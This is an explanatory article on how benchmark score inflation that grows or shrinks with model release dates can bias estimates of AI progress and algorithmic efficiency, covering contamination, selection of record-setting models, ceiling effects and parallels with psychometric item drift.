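# Benchmark Bias That Changes Over Time and Its Effect on AI Progress Trends

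## How benchmark scores become estimates of AI progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks consist of hundreds or thousands of questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Because models released years apart can take the same test, benchmark scores are also the main evidence for how fast AI improves and, when combined with estimates of the computation that went into each model, for how quickly the computation needed for a given ability falls. Both calculations assume that a point on the test represents the same amount of ability regardless of when the model was released. This assumption may be false because scores can include score inflation, the part of a score that does not reflect the ability the benchmark was designed to measure. If newer models' scores include more inflation than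 older models' scores, the estimated rate of progress will be too high, even if nobody has misreported anything.

This worry came up in December 2025 over an unusually high estimate. Aaron Scher, a technical governance researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, posted *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given score fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year. The standard earlier estimate was about 3, but it covered only the first stage of training.

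Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed in the comments that 3 was too low but said that Scher's method overstated the real rate, for three reasons. Later models are more likely to be "benchmaxxed", or tuned to do well on benchmarks. Benchmarks also become more contaminated over time, as test questions and answers end up in training data (Shah thought this was probably a small factor, "but who knows"). And later models more often have reasoning training, which teaches them to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

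Scher accepted the points about tuning and contamination as important limitations but disputed the one about reasoning. Nobody subtracts the gains from a better architecture, since the estimate is meant to measure better methods, and Scher asked why reasoning training should be treated differently. Shah replied that training computation used to be a good proxy for what an ability costs, but isn't for reasoning models, which do much of their work after training, each time someone asks them a question. Neither quantified any of the three objections.

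### Training, answering and scoring

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training covers all later training, including instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. Reasoning training is part of post-training.

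Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text. Scher applied it to Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, and got 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion, or about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Public figures like this usually leave out post-training. Scher believed that post-training added less than a tenth to the training compute of the vast majority of models in the analysis, though some, such as xAI's Grok 4, used a lot of compute for post-training.

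Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers, and it varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind the index that Scher used, reports an example in *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, from November 2026. At its maximum setting, this Anthropic model produced 275 million tokens while completing the index, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. The average task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. Training compute figures include none of this computation.

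Scoring has a difficulty of its own, which is that any single benchmark works only over a narrow range. As the research organisation Epoch AI explains, a bad model and a dreadful one both score 0%, and a very good model and a still better one both score 100%. Models pass through the useful middle so quickly that one benchmark rarely covers enough years for a long trend. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model one number. In Epoch AI's version each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope; an S-shaped curve connects these to the scores. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the curve has this form:

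expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, one four units above 98%, and one six units above 99.8%, so the top models' scores on a nearly solved benchmark differ very little even when their capabilities differ a lot. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to the available scores, which can place two models on the same scale even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks.

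The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) drew on around 40 benchmarks and 200 models in late 2025. Its single score hides differences between skills. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but trailed Claude on software engineering, 164 to 167. The index can also still be inflated, because it rises if developers have tuned their newer models to most of the benchmarks it combines.

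### Two kinds of trend

Four invented models are enough to draw both of the trends at issue.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 16 | 40 |
| B | January 2024 | 64 | 60 |
| C | July 2024 | 2 | 40 |
| D | January 2025 | 256 | 80 |

The simpler trend plots score against release date, using only models that beat every earlier one. In the table, these are A at 40, B at 60 and D at 80, a gain of 20 points a year. Model C is excluded because it set no record. The trend shows how fast the best available model improves, whatever the cause. Here the cause is at least partly higher spending, since the training compute of the record-setting models also quadrupled every year.

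Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for example, fitted several candidate curves to four measures of ability, including the ECI. On three of the four, progress had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. The best fit was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and laboratories have deliberately focused their training. The speed-up may therefore be narrower than it looks, and the graph alone would not show this.

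The other trend fixes the score and follows the price. Choose a threshold, here 40, and ask what is the least training compute with which anyone has reached it so far. In January 2023 the answer was Model A's 16 units. Models B and D pass the threshold too, but they cost more than A and change nothing. In July 2024 Model C got there with 2. That is an eightfold fall in a year and a half, and the yearly factor is

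(16 / 2)^(1 / 1.5) = 4.

Researchers call this yearly factor algorithmic progress. The name is a little misleading because better training data also lowers the compute requirement, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter essay, prefers "software progress". The method, which the essay calls "lines on a graph", requires each model's release date, a measure of its ability and an estimate of its training compute. The compute estimate is often missing because many companies do not publish the details.

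Scher drew one such line for every fifth point on the Artificial Analysis index and averaged the slopes. The scale for compute is logarithmic, so a constant yearly factor appears as a straight line. Each line depends on only a handful of models. For example, the line for the threshold of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which came out about a week before a Claude model that also passed 45 with much less compute. If the Claude model had come out first, Grok 3 would not be on the graph and the line would be less steep.

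Score inflation raises a model's point on the first graph, but on the second it can add a model that should not be there. If three of Model C's 40 points came from training on near-copies of the test questions, Model C never reached an ability of 40. It therefore does not belong on the second graph, and without it the graph no longer shows a fourfold yearly fall.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

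The fixed-score trend measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the minimum compute needed to match an ability falls after some model has first reached it. Frontier progress is the amount that improved methods add to the abilities of the most capable models of the day, for a given growth in compute. It is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with a training run that never happened. To find how much the methods of 2025 contributed to Model D, one would have to train a model to a score of 80 with the methods of 2023 and compare the compute used. Nobody has done this, so researchers usually train a family of models at several sizes with one recipe, measure how performance rises with compute, and extend the curve.

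There are reasons to expect catch-up to be faster. A laboratory that follows another already knows that the result is possible, and often roughly how to achieve it. It can also train on the leading model's output. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the answers of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early case, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps much less at the frontier, because it can bring a small model close to the large one with little compute but doesn't produce a better large model to learn from. On the other hand, if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns for the largest models, better methods may matter most for those models. Scher was unsure how strongly returns diminish on practical tasks.

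Catch-up progress and frontier progress also matter for different practical questions. Catch-up progress determines how soon people with modest budgets can get a dangerous ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon. Frontier progress matters more for arguments about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Fast catch-up progress is weak evidence of fast frontier progress, and Scher's figures cover only catch-up.

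Shah pointed out that measuring pretraining alone would avoid the three objections, since they all concern what happens when a finished model is tested. But this leaves out the gains from post-training and distillation, so it underestimates catch-up. Benchmark scores include those gains, along with any inflation that comes with them.

### Who relies on the trends

Forecasters use both trends to judge when AI will reach some level of ability and whether the pace is changing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, called an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest signal of an acceleration, and *Over eight months of progress in two* used the ECI to examine whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had begun a faster trend. Laboratories use the trends to decide whether a model has reached a threshold in their own safety policies. One of Anthropic's thresholds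 concerns a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress caused by automating AI research. Anthropic tests for this partly with a version of the ECI built on internal benchmarks, as described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. Mythos 5.1 scored about 162, which was above the trend line for models before Mythos Preview, but by about the same margin as other recent models of its class. Anthropic took this, together with internal measures that it mostly keeps confidential, as a sign that progress had not sped up further. The trends also matter to governments, because the same threshold is in the framework Anthropic uses to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Growing inflation of benchmark scores could steepen the slope and cause a false alarm, while shrinking inflation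 could flatten it and hide a real acceleration.

There is little doubt that scores and ability differ. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. But a gap on one date isn't evidence that the trend is wrong. If three of Model A's points had come from the same kind of practice as Model C's, both would have had a true ability of 37, and the fourfold yearly fall would still hold, but for a slightly lower level of ability. Time-varying bias, which is score inflation or deflation whose average size changes with the models' release date, does distort a trend. All three objections claim that the average size does change. Epoch AI's essay guesses that tuning to benchmarks should make readers only slightly more sceptical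 of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent, but admits that it can't be more precise. The question is therefore whether the gap between score and ability changes with release date, and by how much.

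## How a bias that changes with release date distorts a trend

The effect of inflation on a trend follows from some short algebra. Write each model's score as

score = ability + inflation(t) + noise

Here t is the release date in years, and ability is the score the model would get without any inflation. Inflation(t) is the average inflation among models released at that date. Noise covers everything else, such as luck with particular questions, and has no connection with the date. Researchers usually draw a trend as a least-squares line, whose slope is the covariance of score and date (a measure of how far the two rise and fall together) divided by the variance of the date. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so

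measured slope = true slope + Cov(inflation, t) / Var(t)

If inflation is the same at every release date, it has no covariance with date, so the last term is zero and the slope is correct, however inflated the scores are. The table shows four hypothetical models, released a year apart, whose ability rises by 8 points a year.

| Year | Ability | Growing inflation | Score | Fixed inflation | Score |
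|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| 1 | 48 | 2 | 50 | 6 | 54 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 60 | 6 | 62 |
| 3 | 64 | 6 | 70 | 6 | 70 |

When inflation grows, its covariance with release date is 2.5 and the variance of release date is 1.25, so inflation adds 2 points a year to the slope, making it 10. When inflation is fixed at 6 points, the slope is 8, even though the scores are more inflated on average. The last model has the same ability and the same score in both cases, so testing it more carefully would not reveal which slope was wrong. That requires knowing how inflated the older models' scores were. If inflation shrank from 6 points to 0 over the same period, the slope would be 6, and progress would look slower than it was.

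Inflation that is constant in percentage points can still affect a capability index by different amounts. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 53% raises the capability implied by the S-shaped curve by 0.12 units. Going from 95% to 98% raises it by 0.95, about eight times as much. A little inflation therefore raises a model's estimated capability most when its score is near the top of a benchmark, unless its results on harder benchmarks keep the estimate lower.

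### From points to computing power

Efficiency estimates convert points into computing power, which can make a small bias large. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced the method behind Epoch AI's index, use a relation that in base-10 logarithms reads

C = k · log10(F) + b

C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The number k says how many points a tenfold increase in compute buys, and b is algorithmic quality, or how capable the model is for the compute it used. Ho and colleagues first estimate k from families of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe, so that compute is the main difference between them. They then subtract k · log10(F) from each model's capability to get its b, and measure how much b rises per year among leading models. If the rise is Δb, the training compute needed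 for a given capability falls each year by a factor of

10^(Δb / k)

Any inflation in C raises b, because no other term in the equation can account for it. Suppose k is 10 and the true factor is 3 a year, which corresponds to a yearly rise in b of 4.77 points. If inflation grows by 2 points a year, the measured rise is 6.77 points and the estimated factor is 4.75 a year. The bias multiplies the true factor by 10^0.2, or 1.58, whatever the true factor is. Even if methods had not improved at all, they would seem to become 1.58 times as efficient every year. Over three years, the error compounds to a factor of about four.

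With k at 5, the same 2 points multiply the estimate by 10^0.4, or 2.51, so a true factor of 3 is estimated as 7.5. A lower k means that capability rises less with each increase in compute, so a real gain of 2 points would take 2.5 times the compute, compared with 1.58 times when k was 10. A given amount of inflation therefore distorts the estimate more when k is lower. Ho and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty in their own estimates to k, which varied between the families they used.

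Inflation can also bias k, unless all sizes in a family gain equally from it. If larger models gain more, perhaps because they memorise more test questions, k comes out too high and the efficiency estimate too low. The same errors occur when researchers estimate k from all models at once, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Part of the improvement in methods, and part of any growth in inflation, then looks like a return to compute. When Ho and colleagues estimated k this way, they got a higher k and slower algorithmic progress, as expected.

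### Jumps that look like accelerations

Inflation can arrive in a single jump. Suppose ability rises by 8 points a year, and one year all developers adopt a practice that adds 6 points to their models' scores from then on. Scores rise by 14 points that year and by 8 in every other year. An analyst who looks after one year will conclude that the rate of progress has nearly doubled. The average gain since the change falls to 11 points a year after two years and 10 after three. The false acceleration is therefore largest soon after the practice is adopted, when people are most eager to know whether something has changed.

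The distortion also depends on the length of the record. If releases are evenly spaced, a jump in bias of J points in the middle of a period of T years adds about 1.5 × J / T points per year to the slope of a single straight line fitted to the whole period. A six-point jump adds about 1.5 points per year if the record covers six years, and 4.5 if it covers two.

Fitting lines that can jump as well as bend helps separate a sudden jump from a change in slope. Epoch AI fitted such lines when it compared reasoning models with other models. In its update with data from September 2026, the slopes are 14 index points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The reasoning models' line started about 5 points above the other in September 2024, when the first of them came out. A single jump in inflation could account for those 5 points but not for the steeper slope. To explain the whole difference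 in slope, inflation would have to grow by 8 points a year more among reasoning models than among the others.

Ho and colleagues instead looked for one breakpoint in the record of leading models. They found it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and capability rose almost twice as fast afterward. The early date does not rule out a later jump, because if the two parts of the fitted line have to meet, the second may need to start climbing before the jump to reach the higher points after it. The method also produces many false positives, detecting an acceleration in an average of 38% of cases when Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data that had none.

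Analysts have had the same argument about pretraining loss, which involves no benchmark and measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two line segments to the figures and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw objected that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together, which would make much of the change a one-time catch-up. Another user redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's capability index in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), with different selections of models and different lines.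 A jump alone did not fit, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep did. These disputes concern real improvements, but a jump in score inflation would look the same on the graph.

### Choosing the best model at each date

Both kinds of trend described earlier rely on winning models, which are those that set record scores or reach a threshold with the least compute. A model can win because it is good or because its score is inflated, so winners' scores tend to be more inflated than those of other models released at the same time. This excess inflation grows with the number of competing models, so it can affect the trend's slope, which a constant excess would not.

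Suppose that all models released in a given year are equally able, and that inflation and noise together cause their scores to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of 5 models will score 3.5 points above the mean, the best of 20 will score 5.6 points above, and the best of 100 will score 7.5 points above. If the number of releases rises from 5 to 20 a year over three years, the top score rises by an average of 2.1 points, or 0.7 a year, even though neither ability nor average inflation has changed.

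Real models also differ in ability, which weakens the effect. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 4 points and is independent of inflation and noise, which together have a standard deviation of 3. Scores then have a standard deviation of 5, and inflation and noise make up 9/25 of the winner's expected lead over the average. This share is 2.1 points for the best of 5 models and 3.4 for the best of 20, so the false gain falls from 2.1 points to 1.3.

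Such a bias could distort the published trends. Epoch AI fitted its September 2026 trend lines to only 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 earlier record-setting models. When Ho and colleagues had several scores for the same model from different test settings, they used the highest, which favours models that people have tested in more ways. They found faster algorithmic progress when they followed the models with the highest b rather than those with the highest capability. A model can have a high b because it is efficient, but also because its score is inflated or its training compute is underestimated.

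In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI repeated the fits using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they had set records, and still found an acceleration. Because Epoch AI chose these models by how their developers had named them rather than by score, selecting record-setters with inflated scores is unlikely to be the main cause of the acceleration, though it may still add to the slope. Epoch AI also interpolated between records for each day, which keeps periods with more frequent releases from counting for more and looking like faster progress, but does not correct inflation in the records themselves.

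### Errors in the other direction

Scores can also be too low, and if this affects newer models more than older ones, the trend is too flat. A nearly solved benchmark has this effect because its ceiling limits the scores of the leading models but not those of weaker, mostly older ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI progress as outpacing the evaluations built to measure it. A capability index is less affected as long as harder benchmarks are available. Measurements near the top of a scale can also be unreliable even when no ceiling limits the scores. METR's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Globaia, it had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as less reliable, so the figure could be too high or too low.

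Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can reach. If a tenth of the questions reject correct answers, as some tests in the programming benchmark SWE-bench do, a model that should score 50% gets 45% and a model that should score 90% gets 81%. A true gain of 10 points a year then appears as 9. A capability index that assumes scores can reach 100% can understate the gain by much more. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, models that should score 95% and 99% are 1.65 capability units apart. With a tenth of the questions faulty, they score 85.5% and 89.1%, and the estimated gap from that benchmark shrinks to 0.33 units.

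Weak prompting and tooling can make a trend too flat or too steep, depending on which models are affected. If testers give every model the same bare instructions and no tools, they lower the scores most for the models that can make the most use of tools, which are usually the newer ones, and the trend flattens. But if old models were only tested crudely at release, while developers prepare careful setups for new ones, the old scores are too low and the trend is too steep. Ho and colleagues drew part of their data from outside sources that did not use the same setup for every model.

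WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, may be an example of the bare kind. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If so, the result could mean either that the test understates what newer models can do or that their gains elsewhere do not carry over to unfamiliar conditions. The result is also weak evidence, because WeirdML covers only about a year before reasoning models.

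*The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, and then on versions with different wording or framing but the same answer. It turned off random sampling so that the differences could not come from random variation between runs. Rewording raised some scores and lowered others. If wording affects old and new models equally, it only adds noise, but if newer models are less affected by awkward wording, a badly worded test will show a steeper trend than a well-worded one.

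### What the trend is meant to measure

The size of each of these errors depends on how we define the ability in the first equation. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The 22-point difference is progress if the trend is meant to track what models can do, but a distortion if it is meant to track pretraining methods. Pretraining loss would be the better measure of pretraining methods because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

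Training on exam-style questions raises the same issue. The improvement is real if the trend is meant to measure how well models answer exam questions, but some of it is inflation if the trend is meant to measure scientific ability. What the trend is meant to measure also has to stay the same throughout, which is difficult for an index that keeps adding benchmarks. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's and Epoch AI's indexes disagree because Anthropic's gives more weight to coding and Epoch AI's gives more weight to mathematics at the top of the range. If one index shifted its weight from one subject to the other over time, models strong in the newly favoured subject would seem to have improved.

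### The same problem in tests for people

Psychometrics, the study of mental and educational testing, has worked on this problem for decades. A test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), which argues against judging AI with tests designed for humans, gives William Meredith's formal definition from 1993:

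F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the score, ξ the ability, g the group and F the distribution. If the groups are release years, the equation requires equally able models from different years to have the same expected score. Time-varying bias violates this requirement. Weaker forms of invariance require scores to respond equally strongly to ability in every group but let them start from different levels. These are not enough for a trend, because they allow the starting level to rise from year to year, as growing inflation would make it do.

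Psychometricians use the term item parameter drift when a question's difficulty, or how sharply it separates strong from weak candidates, changes between uses of a test. In *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift*, Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger (1988) studied ten years of the College Board's physics test for American school students. They found that some questions had become easier relative to others, and some harder, in line with changes in what physics teachers emphasised. The questions still separated strong from weak students as well as before, so checking only for that would have missed the drift.

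The known causes of item parameter drift resemble the causes of bias suspected in AI benchmarks. *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change* (Han and Guo, 2011) lists security breaches, practice and changes in the curriculum. A leaked question corresponds to contamination, and practice corresponds to training on the test task. *A review of the effects on IRT item parameter estimates* (2010) adds changes to a question's wording and to its position in the test.

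Drift is hard to detect. *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models* (Park, Lee and Xing, 2016) examined 21 questions that an international mathematics study, TIMSS, gave to American eighth-graders in 1999, 2003 and 2007. Repeated questions like these are called anchors, because they are used to put results from different years on one scale. The anchors' estimated difficulty fell by an average of 0.34 units on the ability scale. More than half of that came from a single question, whose estimated difficulty fell by 4 units. However, Park and colleagues fitted each year separately and set average ability to zero each time, so a real improvement among the students would also have made the questions look easier. When every question shifts by the same amount, it is impossible to tell from the answers alone whether the students improved or the test became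 easier.

A sound test question can look faulty when many of the others change. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* describes a common drift statistic that forces all the measured shifts to add up to zero, so if many questions become easier, the unchanged ones appear to become harder. Comparing AI benchmarks with one another carries a similar risk. If most of them are inflated to the same degree, the inflation looks like ability and the uninflated benchmark looks like the exception.

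Research on the Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores between generations, has faced this problem for decades. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* reports that IQ tests often lack measurement invariance over time, and that the gains are concentrated in particular kinds of question. Part of the rise therefore reflects a change in how people handle those questions. A trend can still be measured with an invariant test. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found falling scores on a figural reasoning test that had passed a check for invariance, but only for one narrow skill in one country.

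AI researchers have less data than TIMSS, which had between 2,100 and 4,500 American students per round for its anchors, along with their answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues had 179 models, most of them tested on only a few of the 38 benchmarks. Results for single questions are often unavailable, so they used each benchmark's average score. Their index therefore cannot show whether particular questions have become easier for newer models.

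## Test questions in the training data

Benchmark developers usually publish their test questions online so that others can use them. AI developers train their models on text from the internet, so these questions can contaminate the training data.

### How questions get in

The simplest way for test questions to enter training data is through a web crawl. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper about a family of French and English models, notes that question-and-answer pairs from tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, may appear on ordinary web pages. Other benchmarks require a model to continue passages from open sources such as WikiHow, so the original page contains the answer even if nobody copies the benchmark.

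Test answers can also enter training data through code repositories. A bug-fixing benchmark takes a real bug and the programmers' repair from a public project, and model developers train on recent copies of the same project that already include the repair. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, looked for six such benchmarks in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code that ends in September 2023. The collection contained at least 85% of each benchmark's source projects and between 62% and 79% of its repairs.

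People also discuss and solve test questions online. The programming contest site Codeforces, for example, publishes competitors' solutions after each contest, and many people copy them to GitHub. Researchers who test a model through a company's own service send the questions to that company, which may later train on them. Developers also now generate much of their training data with other models, often by having them rephrase existing texts, so the data can still contain test questions in reworded form.

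The number of copies of a benchmark in a model's training data is roughly the number that existed when the model's developers collected the data, times the share of all existing text they collected, times the share of copies that survived their filters. The number in existence grows as the benchmark ages. The share collected grows with the size of training corpora, which have expanded by a factor of thousands since 2020. Filters reduce the total, typically by deleting passages that share a long run of words with a known test, or files that contain a canary string, a unique marker placed there for this purpose. Unless filters have improved very quickly, a model from 2026 was probably trained on more copies of a 2021 benchmark than a model from 2022 was. This would distort a trend only if more copies also inflated scores more.

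### Soft contamination in Olmo 3

A filter that checks for shared wording misses soft contamination, training data that matches a test question in meaning but not in wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers publish. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total.

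An embedding model first turned every passage and test question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. For each question, the researchers selected 100 passages from each part of the training data, all from the most similar 0.1%, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge them. A passage counted as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. In one example, the test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training passage is a differently written function that does so. A stronger Gemini model then checked the pairs the first had accepted.

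The search found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set and for 100% of those in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they did not search most of the pretraining text. But false matches could also make the figures too high. On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled themselves, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. When it examines 100 candidates per question and one acceptance counts as a match, even a 1% error rate would produce a false match for 63% of questions. The second check reduces this risk but does not remove it.

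Existing filters would have caught few of these duplicates. The researchers reproduced the published methods of several developers, and no single method removed more than 6.5%. Together, the methods removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. The search also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported scores on that benchmark and has since fixed the error.

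To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues wrote new duplicates of questions from three benchmarks and had Claude Opus 4.5 supply worked solutions. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on the original questions from both halves. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for the version of the duplicates that helped most on the half used for training. MuSR consists of reasoning problems told as stories.

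| Benchmark | Before | Practised half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | TrueDetective: 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR the gain was 22 points, and it was just as large on questions whose duplicates the model had never seen. Holding out part of the benchmark and comparing scores on the two parts would therefore not have revealed the inflation. Training on non-duplicate passages on similar topics barely changed the MuSR score, so the gain did not come from the topic alone. ZebraLogic scores hardly rose, and one way of rewriting its puzzles lowered accuracy by almost 9 points.

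Spiesberger and colleagues call the overall pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the gains extend to the rest of a benchmark but mostly not to related ones. The evidence that gains mostly don't extend to related benchmarks is thin. Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing on TrueDetective with or without the training, and ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval was the only related test that was both similar to the training questions and not too hard for the model. The score on it rose by 12 points, so at least some of what the model learned from the MBPP duplicates was programming.

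A further experiment used a duplication rate closer to what a model might encounter in practice. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They mixed duplicates of half of MuSR into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate and trained three models for ten passes. On the unseen half, the contaminated versions beat the clean versions by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the clean version got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The rate is realistic only for a benchmark as commonplace as MBPP, whose exercises resemble those in any Python course. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched.

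These results show that soft contamination can inflate scores, but they come from one training corpus at one date. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that soft contamination has grown along with training corpora and accounts for part of the recent gains on reasoning benchmarks. They did not test this by running the same search on an earlier Olmo model's training data.

### The contamination paradox

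There is also good evidence that leaked questions can have almost no effect. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on educational web text mixed with questions from seven benchmarks, with 4 to 144 copies of each question. They then compared the models' accuracy on those questions with their accuracy on questions from the same benchmarks that were left out of the training data.

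When Bordt and colleagues trained models on 7 billion tokens, including four copies of each test question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. Larger models memorise more, but training on more text reduced the gain. The "Chinchilla" rule of thumb says a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. In the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount and had no detectable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

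The reason is that models forget the questions as training continues. When the researchers inserted the questions early and then trained on clean text for another five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, even 144 copies of each question left no measurable advantage. In OLMo-7B, a larger model and a predecessor of Olmo 3, four copies of each question raised accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared during the next 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the small-scale experiment and also found forgetting, though the questions with 144 copies kept a statistically significant advantage. The paper suggests that this group of questions may have been slightly easier.

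*The Contamination Paradox* tries to explain why leaked test questions can have a strong effect in some cases and a negligible one in others. It argues that memorisation depends on a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much it can reduce its training loss by memorising the test). The incentive depends on the test's share of the training data, so a thousand copies of the test create a strong incentive in a small corpus but a very weak one in a huge corpus.

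In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 344 million parameters on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models, but at around 100 copies they jumped to the ceiling. MATH has about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its data. The same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take more than 200,000 copies. Larger models need a smaller share, so fewer copies could have the same effect on them, but accidental copying is very unlikely to produce anywhere near 200,000.

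Inflation from questions that leak word for word into pretraining data therefore grows over time only if the copies multiply faster than the rest of the corpus, or if models' growing capacity outweighs the dilution. Developers have also moved well beyond Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times that ratio. This should make its scores less inflated than those of older models that saw less text for their size, so the measured trend would be too flat. The effect is weaker for the largest models, because 15 trillion tokens is less than twice the Chinchilla ratio for a model with 405 billion parameters. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the training settings that Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter version has probably forgotten the first 10% of its data, whereas OLMo-7B has forgotten the first 40%.

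Models forget less of a leak that comes late in training, because little new text follows it. *Gaperon*'s developers deliberately added entire test sets late in training, and scores rose substantially. The copies of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's training data also came near the end of training, in the reinforcement learning data. Repeating training data also reduces forgetting. When Bordt and colleagues kept training on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text, the advantage from the leaked questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. If developers run short of new text and reuse what they have, the effects of old leaks may last longer.

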